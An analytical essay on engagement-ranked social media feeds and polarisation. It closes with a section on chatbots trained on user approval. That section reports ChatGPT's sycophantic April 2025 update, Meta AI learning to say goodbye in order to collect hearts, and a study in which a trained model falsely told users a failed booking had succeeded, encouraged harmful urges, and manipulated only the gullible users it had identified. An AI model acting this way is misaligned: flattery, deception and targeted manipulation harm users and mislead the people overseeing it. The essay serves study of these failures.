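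Published data support part of the story. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They sampled a tenth of these pages and groups, used a language model to label about 187 million posts as political or not, and compared the posts published after January 2018 with a forecast based on earlier years. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast, although the number of political posts barely changed. The increase is relative, so a share of 18% would become about 21%.

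Zaman and colleagues infer that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts. But they counted the posts that pages published, not the posts that Facebook showed to people. It therefore seems more likely that non-political pages posted less than expected, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their posts. A forecast also cannot fully separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other events in 2018, including the US midterm elections.

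Other published findings are less favourable to the parties' account. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers news outlets in six countries, including Poland. Negative posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other posts, and negativity had no effect on sharing. Results varied a lot between outlets, and parties are not news outlets, so the Polish team may still have been right about its own posts. But the study counts against the idea that negativity increases engagement for everyone. Facebook (2018) also pointed to three outside studies that found the volume of false news on the platform was falling that year.

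### Which fixes did Facebook adopt?

The company's data scientists traced much of the trouble to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content unusually common. One part of the formula, called "downstream MSI" (short for "meaningful social interactions"), raised a post in a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could thus rise in one person's feed because it was likely to start an argument among strangers. In early tests, weakening this part for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

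Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other topics. After meeting Zuckerberg in April 2020, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced the MSI metric two years earlier, partly to benefit communities, but it would now reject a change that might benefit them if the change materially lowered MSI.

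The company was more willing to experiment in countries where it feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked staff post, describes a plan for a one-month test in most of its highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three groups, totalling 3% of users, would each get one change, and another 1% would be the control group. The first change would slow down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, the second would demote posts two or more reshares away from the original, and the third would drop the downstream prediction for all topics. Staff wanted the third change because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in those countries. They planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation as well as interactions and sessions, but the post does not include results.

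Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cites a Washington Post report that by 2019 data scientists had found misinformation and low-quality news to be disproportionately common in posts that drew "angry" reactions. Facebook cut the reaction's value from 5 points to 1.5, then planned to cut it to zero around October 2020. Before proposing zero, staff discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

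*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes an earlier fix that fared worse, drawing on leaked documents and interviews with people who knew of the work. Someone who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts influences an engagement-ranked feed far more than someone who interacts with 15, and Facebook's most active accounts were much more partisan than average. A proposal called "Sparing Sharing" would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of policy, worried that this would punish publishers who merely had enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved it, but at a fifth of the proposed strength. In September 2018, according to people who were present, managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual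 value".

### Facebook's defence

When the Wall Street Journal published its findings, a Facebook spokesperson said: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Facebook replied more fully in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from October 2021. It argued that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and has fallen in several countries where social media use is high. It also said that misinformation spreads through messaging apps that don't rank content, and that it made the 2018 change because research showed that contact with friends and family was better for people's well-being. It conceded that users became more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

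These are reasonable arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. But its staff had mostly made the narrower claim that the scoring rule favoured hostile posts and that some publishers and parties had responded by producing more of them. That could be true in Poland even if American polarisation has much older causes. The memo does not discuss the parties' complaints, though these do not show that anyone's attitudes changed. Academic experiments on Facebook in 2020 tested that more directly.

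### The "bad for the world" tests

Facebook had also been asking users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) saw a leaked summary of the results, and their article, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, is the only detailed public account of what happened next. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to the summary. So the team tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable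 posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

Evidence of a conflict between what is good for a community and what is good for a platform is usually indirect. The complaints from Poland, for instance, came from a few parties, while the growth in daily users came from the company's own tests. In this case, a single team made one change to the feed and recorded its effect on both the community and the platform. Facebook also took the unusual step of asking whether posts were bad for the world, which could reveal harm to other people that its usual signals missed. Some of the 100 members who enjoyed mocking the next street, for example, might have admitted that such posts were bad for the world.

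Facebook still collected these judgements one person at a time, and nobody had to hear a different view before answering. Some people may have marked down posts from the other political side, or accurate reports of terrible events. Roose and colleagues do not say whether users agreed about which posts were bad.

They also give no figures for how far sessions fell, how many people took part or how long the tests lasted. The size of the fall matters because losing 0.1% of sessions for a better feed is a much smaller sacrifice than losing 5%. Even a large fall might have been temporary. YouTube's loss of watch time was temporary when it demoted tabloid-style videos, and Facebook's own long-run test of removing quality signals gives reason to suspect the same here. Fewer sessions need not mean that users were worse off, since they may have been cutting out visits they would have regretted. The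 second test changed both the number of posts and the strength of the demotion, so we can't tell which change brought the sessions back.

The summary also does not show an executive rejecting the stronger version. The team itself looked for another approach, although staff knew that executives watched sessions closely. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never decides on a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no power over such decisions.

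Days after the US election of November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed, as an emergency measure, to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make it permanent. Published evidence suggests the effect was modest. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans, in which daily visits to low-quality publishers fell but their month-to-month traffic hardly changed.

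### From less politics to personal settings

In February 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show people less political content, which it said many users had asked for. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) logged the changes publicly in *Political Content in Feeds*. In August 2021 the company started to put "less emphasis" on predictions that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more on predictions that they would give negative feedback. It applied the reduced weights worldwide in July 2022. A leaked internal statement, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from the Wall Street Journal, used stronger wording and described taking away "all weight" from predicted comments and shares when ranking civic posts. Facebook had promoted both signals in 2018.

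News became much less visible. Talaga and colleagues examined 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations and found that average reactions fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages such as sports leagues and shops rose. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the comparison starts around the 2020 election, when interest in news was unusually high. But the outlets kept posting at a similar rate, and the steepest drops came around the time of Facebook's announced changes. The steady posting rate may be why Zaman and colleagues, who counted posts published, found that the 2021 change had almost no effect.

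The sources disagree about whether the quality of news improved. Talaga and colleagues measured reactions and found that low-quality outlets lost the most. Social Media Today, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on internal information, says that views of publishers Facebook considered high-quality fell more than views of less trusted ones, and that complaints about misinformation rose. The two accounts use different measures, and the second covers an earlier and shorter period, but either way, removing a bad signal did not guarantee better posts. In April 2023 Facebook said it was giving more weight to surveys about whether posts were informative, meaningful or worth people's time.

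Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, reversed course in January 2025. It now treats political posts more like any others, may recommend them from accounts that a user does not follow, and lets users choose to see more or less of them. Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions to news posts rose from 633 to 1,193, though only for low- and medium-quality outlets. Their data end in mid-February 2025, and the rise seems to have begun around early December, before the announcement, so the aftermath of the election may explain part of it. Meta also switched off a US system for limiting the spread of likely hoaxes, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, which draws on an internal document. The company's own analyses had found that such software could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

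The public log lists no change to the political policy after May 2025, and Meta's newer tools continue the move towards personal choice. In October 2026 Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt that lets people add or remove interests in plain language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the controls cover both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. A Polish voter could use them to ask for fewer political attacks in her own feed, but Polish parties would have as much reason as before to write those attacks unless a great many other people did the same.

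## Do engagement-ranked feeds damage relations between groups?

Facebook's staff came to believe that its ranking rewarded hostility, and academics have since tested this idea with experiments on Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Nearly all the participants were Americans, so the groups are usually Democrats and Republicans. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 degrees and the other party 35 has a gap of 40, which is about average.

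The results seem to conflict. Engagement ranking puts more anger into people's feeds, but people who switch to a chronological feed feel no differently about the other party. Experiments that moved hostile posts down or added better ones have found small improvements.

### More anger than users asked for

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined which tweets Twitter's ranking selected. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 users' ranked feeds, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet, including how angry its author seemed, how the tweet made the user feel about each political party, and whether the user wanted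 to see tweets like it.

The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger. SD measures how widely scores are spread, and a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 SD as a small difference and 0.5 SD as a medium one. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets also expressed more animosity towards political opponents (0.24 SD). After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

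Users' answers suggest that they don't like angry tweets, at least about politics. They rated the ranked tweets barely higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), and they rated the ranked political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking kept people on the service for longer, so it seems to have followed their behaviour rather than their stated wishes. But the study doesn't show lasting harm. Someone who has just read an attack on Republicans may think less of them only for a minute.

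Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and made the new feed from the ten highest. It contained less anger and animosity than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. They found no significant difference between the two feeds in how users felt about the parties afterwards.

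The neighbourhood forum could have the same problem. If it asked residents which posts they wanted, they might well keep the ones mocking the next street and drop the ones mocking their own. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because each user had only twenty tweets to choose from, and there might have been no polite ones from opponents among them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. But the researchers, not the users, had decided that hostility should count against a tweet.

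### Why did switching the ranking off change so little?

If ranking adds hostility, removing it might improve how people feel about their opponents. Meta and a group of outside academics tested this around the 2020 US election, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the findings. One experiment showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for about three months. Another removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. A third experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December, cut what people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Facebook advertised the reshare study to 14.6 million users, of whom 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part.

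None of the three changes had a statistically significant effect on affective polarisation, although all of them clearly altered what people saw. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half.

The academics suggested several reasons. Political content is a small part of what most people see on Facebook, and they also come across politics elsewhere. Three months may be too short. People with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked. Michael Wagner, the academic who assessed the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

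A chronological feed also changes several things at once. On Facebook it cut incivility, but it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also showed people less content from their own side and slightly less from the other side. If some of these changes improve feelings between groups and others worsen them, the average effect could be close to zero even though the posts people see affect how they feel.

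In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore moved only the posts they thought were harmful. The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 X users, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility towards the other party or towards democratic norms, such as support for violence or opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four signs made up about a tenth of the average feed. After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers spent a week pushing these posts far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

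People who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more of them ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Feelings shifted by about the same amount in both groups, although exposure fell by 91% in the first and rose by only 23% in the second. Added posts may have more influence, perhaps because the researchers chose ones that matched the reader's own politics, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

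Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and infer that any effect would be small. The effect on likes may be larger than they infer. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it is a drop of about a sixth, which a platform would notice.

Still, the experiment makes Meta's null results less surprising. Politics and social issues made up 32% of what these X users saw, while links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. The first category is broader, but the difference is large. If removing nearly all the most hostile posts from very political feeds moves people by about two degrees, a less direct change to less political feeds could easily have an effect too small to detect.

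Another possibility is that turning a ranking off does not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), with 4,965 X users in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off.

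Switching the ranked feed on moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People still see posts from the accounts they follow after they turn the ranking off.

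This may help explain why Meta's chronological feed left political opinions unchanged. But it cannot easily explain why affective polarisation did not respond to switching in either direction. On a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, the effect was −0.004 SD for people who switched the ranking on and 0.002 SD for those who switched it off. If a ranked feed quickly did lasting damage to feelings about the other party, those feelings should have worsened in the first group. However, people in that group may have been unusual, since they had chosen to avoid the default feed, and many had probably used it before.

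X's ranking also changed several things at once. It made posts by political activists 27% more likely to appear and entertainment 21% more likely, while cutting posts from news organisations by 58%. So it remains plausible that this null result and Meta's arose because the comparison was too blunt to isolate the effect of any one change.

### What people come to believe about each other

A feed could also mislead people about how hostile others are, even if their own feelings stay the same. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in Nature. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky each received one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the large platforms do, and another showed the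 newest posts first. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", demoted toxic posts and those from very frequent posters, and favoured constructive posts.

After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological one. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) adds that it contained 57.3% more political posts, and that its users overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other side. According to a summary of the underlying article, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed raised perceived dislike of the other party by about 4.5 points but had no significant effect on users' own political sectarianism. That misperception could still do damage if people act on what they think their neighbours believe, but the experiment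 didn't test this.

Contrary to the team's expectations, users of the engagement feed underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. (Northwestern's release quotes Brady as saying the reverse, but the other two accounts agree on this version.) Brady suspects that people see toxic posts surrounded by arguments and conclude that everyone disapproves.

The alternative feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, partly because it was designed to demote toxic posts. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. But the alternative feed did not significantly reduce perceived animosity. Bluesky's users lean left, and they may have joined to escape the kind of feed found on X.

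Only 13.6% of participants ever interacted with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of those interactions. A similar imbalance motivated the "Sparing Sharing" proposal at Facebook.

Brady's team measured what people believed about each other, while Jason Burton and colleagues measured whether two political groups came to agree on the issues. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes how Burton's team first had 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on these topics, read a feed of three posts, and stated their beliefs again.

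The researchers compared five ways of choosing posts. "Personalised engagement", which selected posts that the reader's own political camp had approved, left people most divided and least accurate, yet readers rated these posts as more insightful. Bridging-based ranking, which favours posts approved by people who usually disagree, increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another method, which picked posts expected to improve the group's accuracy, improved factual judgements.

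The university's release gives no effect sizes, and three posts are far less exposure than months of scrolling. People can also agree more without liking each other any better. But both the personalised feed and the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences relied on approval. In both cases, giving people more of what they or their allies approved of did little to improve relations with the other side.

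### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, began with a competition in which researchers proposed better feeds and a panel of experts judged the entries. The team chose three entries and added two rankings of its own, based on software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund the work. The team randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' normal feeds. For users assigned to a new ranking, a browser extension rearranged posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

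The table shows the effect of each ranking compared with the control group. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
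| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
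| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

Polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD overall. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so a narrowing of this size would reverse about two and a half years of growth. The thermometer result alone is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the result for the combined index, which also measures how comfortable people are with having friends from each party, is significant.

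About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling warmer towards the other party and half from feeling cooler towards their own, though neither part is statistically significant alone. Only the first is clearly an improvement in relations between the groups. The result is also less similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees than it looks, because that figure measures only warmth towards the other party.

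The paper's subtitle promises less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browsers that the researchers could track, so changes that look tiny in minutes amount to a fall of about 7% on Facebook, a rise of 11% on X and a fall of 11% on Reddit (0.2 minutes). Facebook probably wouldn't welcome such results, though X might. Total time across the three services fell by about 2%, which is only weak evidence of a real decline.

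These figures also seem to contain an error. The reported effects on time for all five rankings are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate results would be about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. If the reported figures describe only two rankings, the rise on X was probably less than half the figure in the abstract. The pattern also did not hold for every ranking, since Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day.

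Users reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something "bad for the world". The combined score fell by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the score may have fallen because the team had no chance to test the rankings with users first, or because more news about the other side is "kind of a downer".

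The statistical evidence for this harm, a fall in user experience, is stronger than the evidence for the benefit, a fall in polarisation. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten tests there is a fair chance that at least one will pass the 5% level by luck. Under a strict correction for this, the harm would remain significant but the benefit would not. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the result is consistent with earlier work.

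The experiment found no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. News knowledge did not change significantly overall or among Democrats, but it fell by 0.15 SD among people who were not Democrats. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### How far does the Challenge result carry?

The researchers could change feeds only in a desktop browser, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. This probably made the measured effects smaller than if the rankings had covered all of a person's use. The researchers recruited users who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. These users were not typical, since most people use social media mainly on their phones.

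Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The dropout rate was about the same in every group, so dropout is unlikely to have created a false difference between them. But those who stayed may be unusually patient or unusually willing to answer surveys.

"Six months" also needs qualification. The final survey was in mid-January, about four months after the first two rankings started and a little over three months after the others. The main estimate also draws on a survey in the week before the election, when three of the rankings had run for only about a month on X and Reddit, and for a week or two on Facebook. Stray and colleagues argue that users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so the effects should last. That is reasonable, but the experiment did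 not measure anyone's feelings after six months of a new feed.

Pooling the five rankings was part of the original plan, and it made a small average effect easier to detect. Pooling tests whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarisation, but this is less useful to a company that has to pick one ranking. Only two of the five had significant effects of their own, and the experiment was too small to establish that these two were better than the others. The table therefore doesn't show that Add News works and Diverse Approval doesn't.

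Democrats made up 62% of the sample, but the effect on polarisation was much the same for them (−0.026 SD) as for everyone else (−0.032 SD), so the imbalance is less of a concern. The choice of platform may matter more. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the effect was −0.015 SD and not significant. X may account for much of the overall effect, although the estimate for this smaller group is also less precise.

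Together with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the Challenge makes it fairly likely that showing people different posts can slightly improve feelings between parties. The team thinks Meta found no effect because it tested other changes, such as removing reshares, rather than promoting constructive posts. For comparison, one-off exercises such as a conversation or a quiz reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees. But those effects tend to fade, and the exercises are hard to give to everyone, whereas a platform can change every user's feed at once.

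### What trials on individual users cannot detect

All of these experiments compared individual users while everyone around them carried on as before, so they don't measure the full effect of a platform changing its ranking for everyone.

Suppose the neighbourhood forum tests a calmer feed on 10 of its 1,000 residents. They see fewer posts mocking the next street, and their feelings toward that street warm by 2 degrees. But the man who writes those posts has 990 readers on the old feed, whose comments still push his posts up, so he has no reason to stop. If the whole forum switched, he would lose most of his audience and might start writing about something else. Neighbours would also share his posts less often, because fewer people would see them.

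A simple model separates the two effects. Let d be the effect on a resident of changing her own feed, and s the additional effect on her of changing everyone else's. If a share k of residents get the new feed, and the second effect grows in proportion to k, then

Change for residents with the new feed = d + k × s

Change for residents with the old feed = k × s

Difference between the groups = d

The experiment measures only d, even if half the street takes part, because the effect of other people's feeds reaches both the treatment and control groups and cancels out. If everyone switched, the change would be d + s. If d = 2 and s = 5, the experiment would measure a 2-degree improvement, but full adoption would bring 7 degrees. If s were −3 instead, the experiment would measure the same improvement, but full adoption would make relations 1 degree worse.

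Stray and colleagues expect s to be favourable. They cite evidence that less polarised people share less polarising material, and argue that journalists and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. Complaints from Polish and Spanish parties about Facebook's 2018 change suggest that politicians do respond to such incentives. But creators could learn to write attacks that software scores as compassionate, another case of Goodhart's law. Hostile or bored users could also switch to another service. When Meta gave people a chronological feed, they moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube.

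The null results have the same limitation. Meta's experiments suggest that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on their feelings about the other party. They can't show whether years of ranking made politics more hostile for everyone, because such a change would have reached both the treatment and control groups. The audit by Milli and colleagues may also understate the effect of ranking. If Twitter users had already learned to write the kind of tweets that its ranking rewarded, their chronological feeds would contain more of those tweets too.

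To measure s, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities that have little contact with each other, and compare them with communities that kept the old feed. A browser extension can't do this, because a few thousand volunteers scattered across a country are far too small an audience for any politician to write for. Facebook could have tried it in the high-risk countries where it planned to test its "big levers", but under that plan, each change went to about 1% of users.

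## Does the same thing happen to chatbots trained on what users like?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated people more than the facts justified. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

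This case resembles Facebook's 2018 change. In both cases, a company gave more weight to what users respond to, its usual measures looked fine, and the product got worse in a way those measures didn't capture.

OpenAI trains its chatbot with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the new signal, together with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

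Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Invented numbers can show how changes that are harmless separately do damage together. In the earlier example, a resident asks whether her angry reply is fair. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a reassuring one. The thumbs signal scores the reassuring answer 0.4 higher, as it would if people preferred it 60–40, and training uses the average of the two signals. A second change, perhaps to the training data, shifts the score by another 0.2 towards reassurance.

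| Training set-up | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | +0.6 |
| Thumbs signal added | (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = +0.1 |
| Second change only | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 |
| Both | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |

Training still favours the frank answer if only one change is made, but it favours reassurance if both are. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so nobody outside the company can say how close the earlier version was to favouring reassurance.

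### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions, checked it for safety, had experienced staff try it and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The model generally did well on the fixed questions, but none of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and a chatbot that tells an angry woman she is right would have passed them.

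The A/B test compared the old and new versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who tried the update seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because training had just pushed the model towards answers that get a thumbs-up, and the test used the same ratings as a measure.

Staff who talked to the model came closer to spotting the problem. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

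OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the Sunday night, then spent about a day restoring the old version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small ones. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and it mentioned exploring public input into the chatbot's default behaviour.

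This account comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote it within a week or so and described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Without a version trained on everything except the thumbs signal, we can't tell how much that signal contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI caught and reversed this update quickly because the behaviour was obvious within two days of the full release, but a milder shift could have passed the same tests and stayed.

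### Training on hearts

Meta ran a cleaner experiment on its own chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to the heart emoji, which users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers fitted a model to a million replies to predict the chance of a heart, counting no reaction as a no. They added its prediction to two other reward signals, helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

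| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to only 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens. The helpfulness scores come from a model fitted to the judgements of trained annotators, so the third row means that annotators would probably have thought less of the replies that users liked more. Safety scores fell too, partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one. The paper's list of findings describes the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which understates a 16% drop.

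The goodbyes are a textbook case of Goodhart's law. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Feeds that learn from time spent tend to keep people scrolling, whereas this chatbot, trained on hearts, tended to end the conversation. What goes wrong depends on the signal, so not every system trained on user reactions becomes harder to leave.

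The hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the replies became more cheerful. The study shows, with real users, that a company can increase approval while worsening qualities its own annotators value. It is not direct evidence of sycophancy, because Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot sided with users in their disputes.

### How far can training on approval go?

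Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what happens if users reward answers that harm them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that behaved well in nearly all their tests before training. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-ups. In one setting, a user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. After training, the chatbot would report that the booking had succeeded or try to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users describe a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and approve of replies that support it, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

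The researchers then made the test more realistic by letting only some users reward such encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the trained chatbot identified them from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

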